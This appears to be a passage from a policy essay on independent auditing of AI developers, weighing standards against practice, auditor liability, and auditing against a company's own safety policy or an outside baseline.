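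The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding. The pollution experiment in Gujarat supports the general idea, because auditors there reported more truthfully when someone other than the audited company assigned, paid and checked them. But a company could still refuse to let an independently funded auditor in unless the law guaranteed access.

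Auditors are asking for rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the accord, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that careful auditors need protection from careless ones who undercut them. Both writers have a commercial interest in such rules, since accreditation keeps out competitors. But they are right that companies have an obvious reason to choose a cheap, lenient auditor over a thorough one.

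### Standards first or practice first

One argument for setting standards before auditing is that an audit without a fixed standard rarely forces anyone to act. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, argues that assessing a system against a defined standard can trigger required repairs or decide whether a product may enter the market (CDT, 2025). An auditor who can say only that a company's security "could be stronger" will find it harder to get either result. Without a common standard, companies can also choose the auditor with the most lenient one.

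The opposing view is that nobody knows enough yet to write good standards. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) itself acknowledges that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want and that there is little agreement on the main risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants evaluation science, best practice and tools to advance in parallel with longer-term standards. Its members would benefit from this because they would face fewer firm requirements in the meantime, but the argument has some historical support. Britain introduced an audit requirement in 1844, nearly a century before the ICAEW issued its first recommendations on accounting principles in 1942. In the EU, waiting for standards helped delay the rules for high-risk AI.

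Legal liability can affect which questions auditors choose to answer. NTIA's *Independent evaluations*, part of a US government report, cites a commenter who thought that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, audits should come as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An auditor who fears a lawsuit will prefer to check whether the company ran the tests on its list rather than judge whether its model is safe enough to release. Liability for careless work might therefore make audits more accurate but less useful.

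Both sides could get most of what they want if legislators treated procedure and thresholds separately. Legislators could set rules now on access, conflicts of interest, publication and who must respond to a finding, because such rules don't depend on unsettled science and other industries have used them for decades. Thresholds for a model's capabilities need more trial and error, so auditors could set provisional ones for each audit and publish them before testing starts. After a few rounds of audits, a public body could compare the results and turn the best thresholds into standards.

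Standards can develop from audit practice only if people can see that practice. If six auditors use six different methods and the companies keep the reports confidential, the field will gain little shared knowledge in the first year. Anyone who argues for learning from practice should therefore also argue for publishing the methods and main findings. Companies that want to control publication weaken their own case for waiting to set standards.

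### The company's policy or an outside baseline

An auditor also needs to know whose rules to apply. Illinois chose the company's own safety policy. This makes sense because the policy describes the company's actual systems, the company can update it faster than a legislature could, and the company has no excuse for breaking rules it wrote itself. An audit against that policy can reveal that a developer broke its own rules by skipping a test or overruling its safety team.

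Auditing developers against their own promises can penalize those that promise more. Suppose one developer promises to test all 12 of its models before anyone uses them, including internal ones, and misses one. Another promises to test only its major public releases, and it tests the only one it has. The first fails the audit after testing 11 models, while the second passes after testing one. The first developer may well promise less when it next updates its policy.

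Company policies also leave gaps. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks covered by the policies of seven developers, by two state laws on AI safety and by the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI:

| Risk | Company policies | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behaviour | Partly | Partly | Fully |
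| Theft and sabotage | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Harm from people's interaction with AI | Partly | Not covered | Partly |

The comparison shows which risks a document covers but not how strict it is. Still, an auditor who checked a company only against its own policy could miss part of every category except theft and sabotage. The last row matters most to people worried about everyday harm. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or even protect companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as one that appears to have been too narrow to change much. An audit focused on catastrophes could repeat that mistake if a company used a clean report on cyberattacks to reassure the parents of teenagers dependent on its chatbot.

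An outside baseline has its own problems. Legislators may choose the wrong measure, and a rule written for this year's models may be irrelevant to next year's. Companies may also do no more than a common minimum requires. But an auditor can use more than one baseline. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company's claims and compare its practices with regulations and industry best practice.

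In their report, auditors should then give separate verdicts on whether the company kept its promises and whether its practices met the outside minimum. In the invented case, the first developer would be found to have broken its promises but might meet the minimum, while the second would be found to have kept its promises but might not meet the minimum. If the first developer then weakened its policy to get a better verdict on its promises, its verdict against the outside minimum would not improve.
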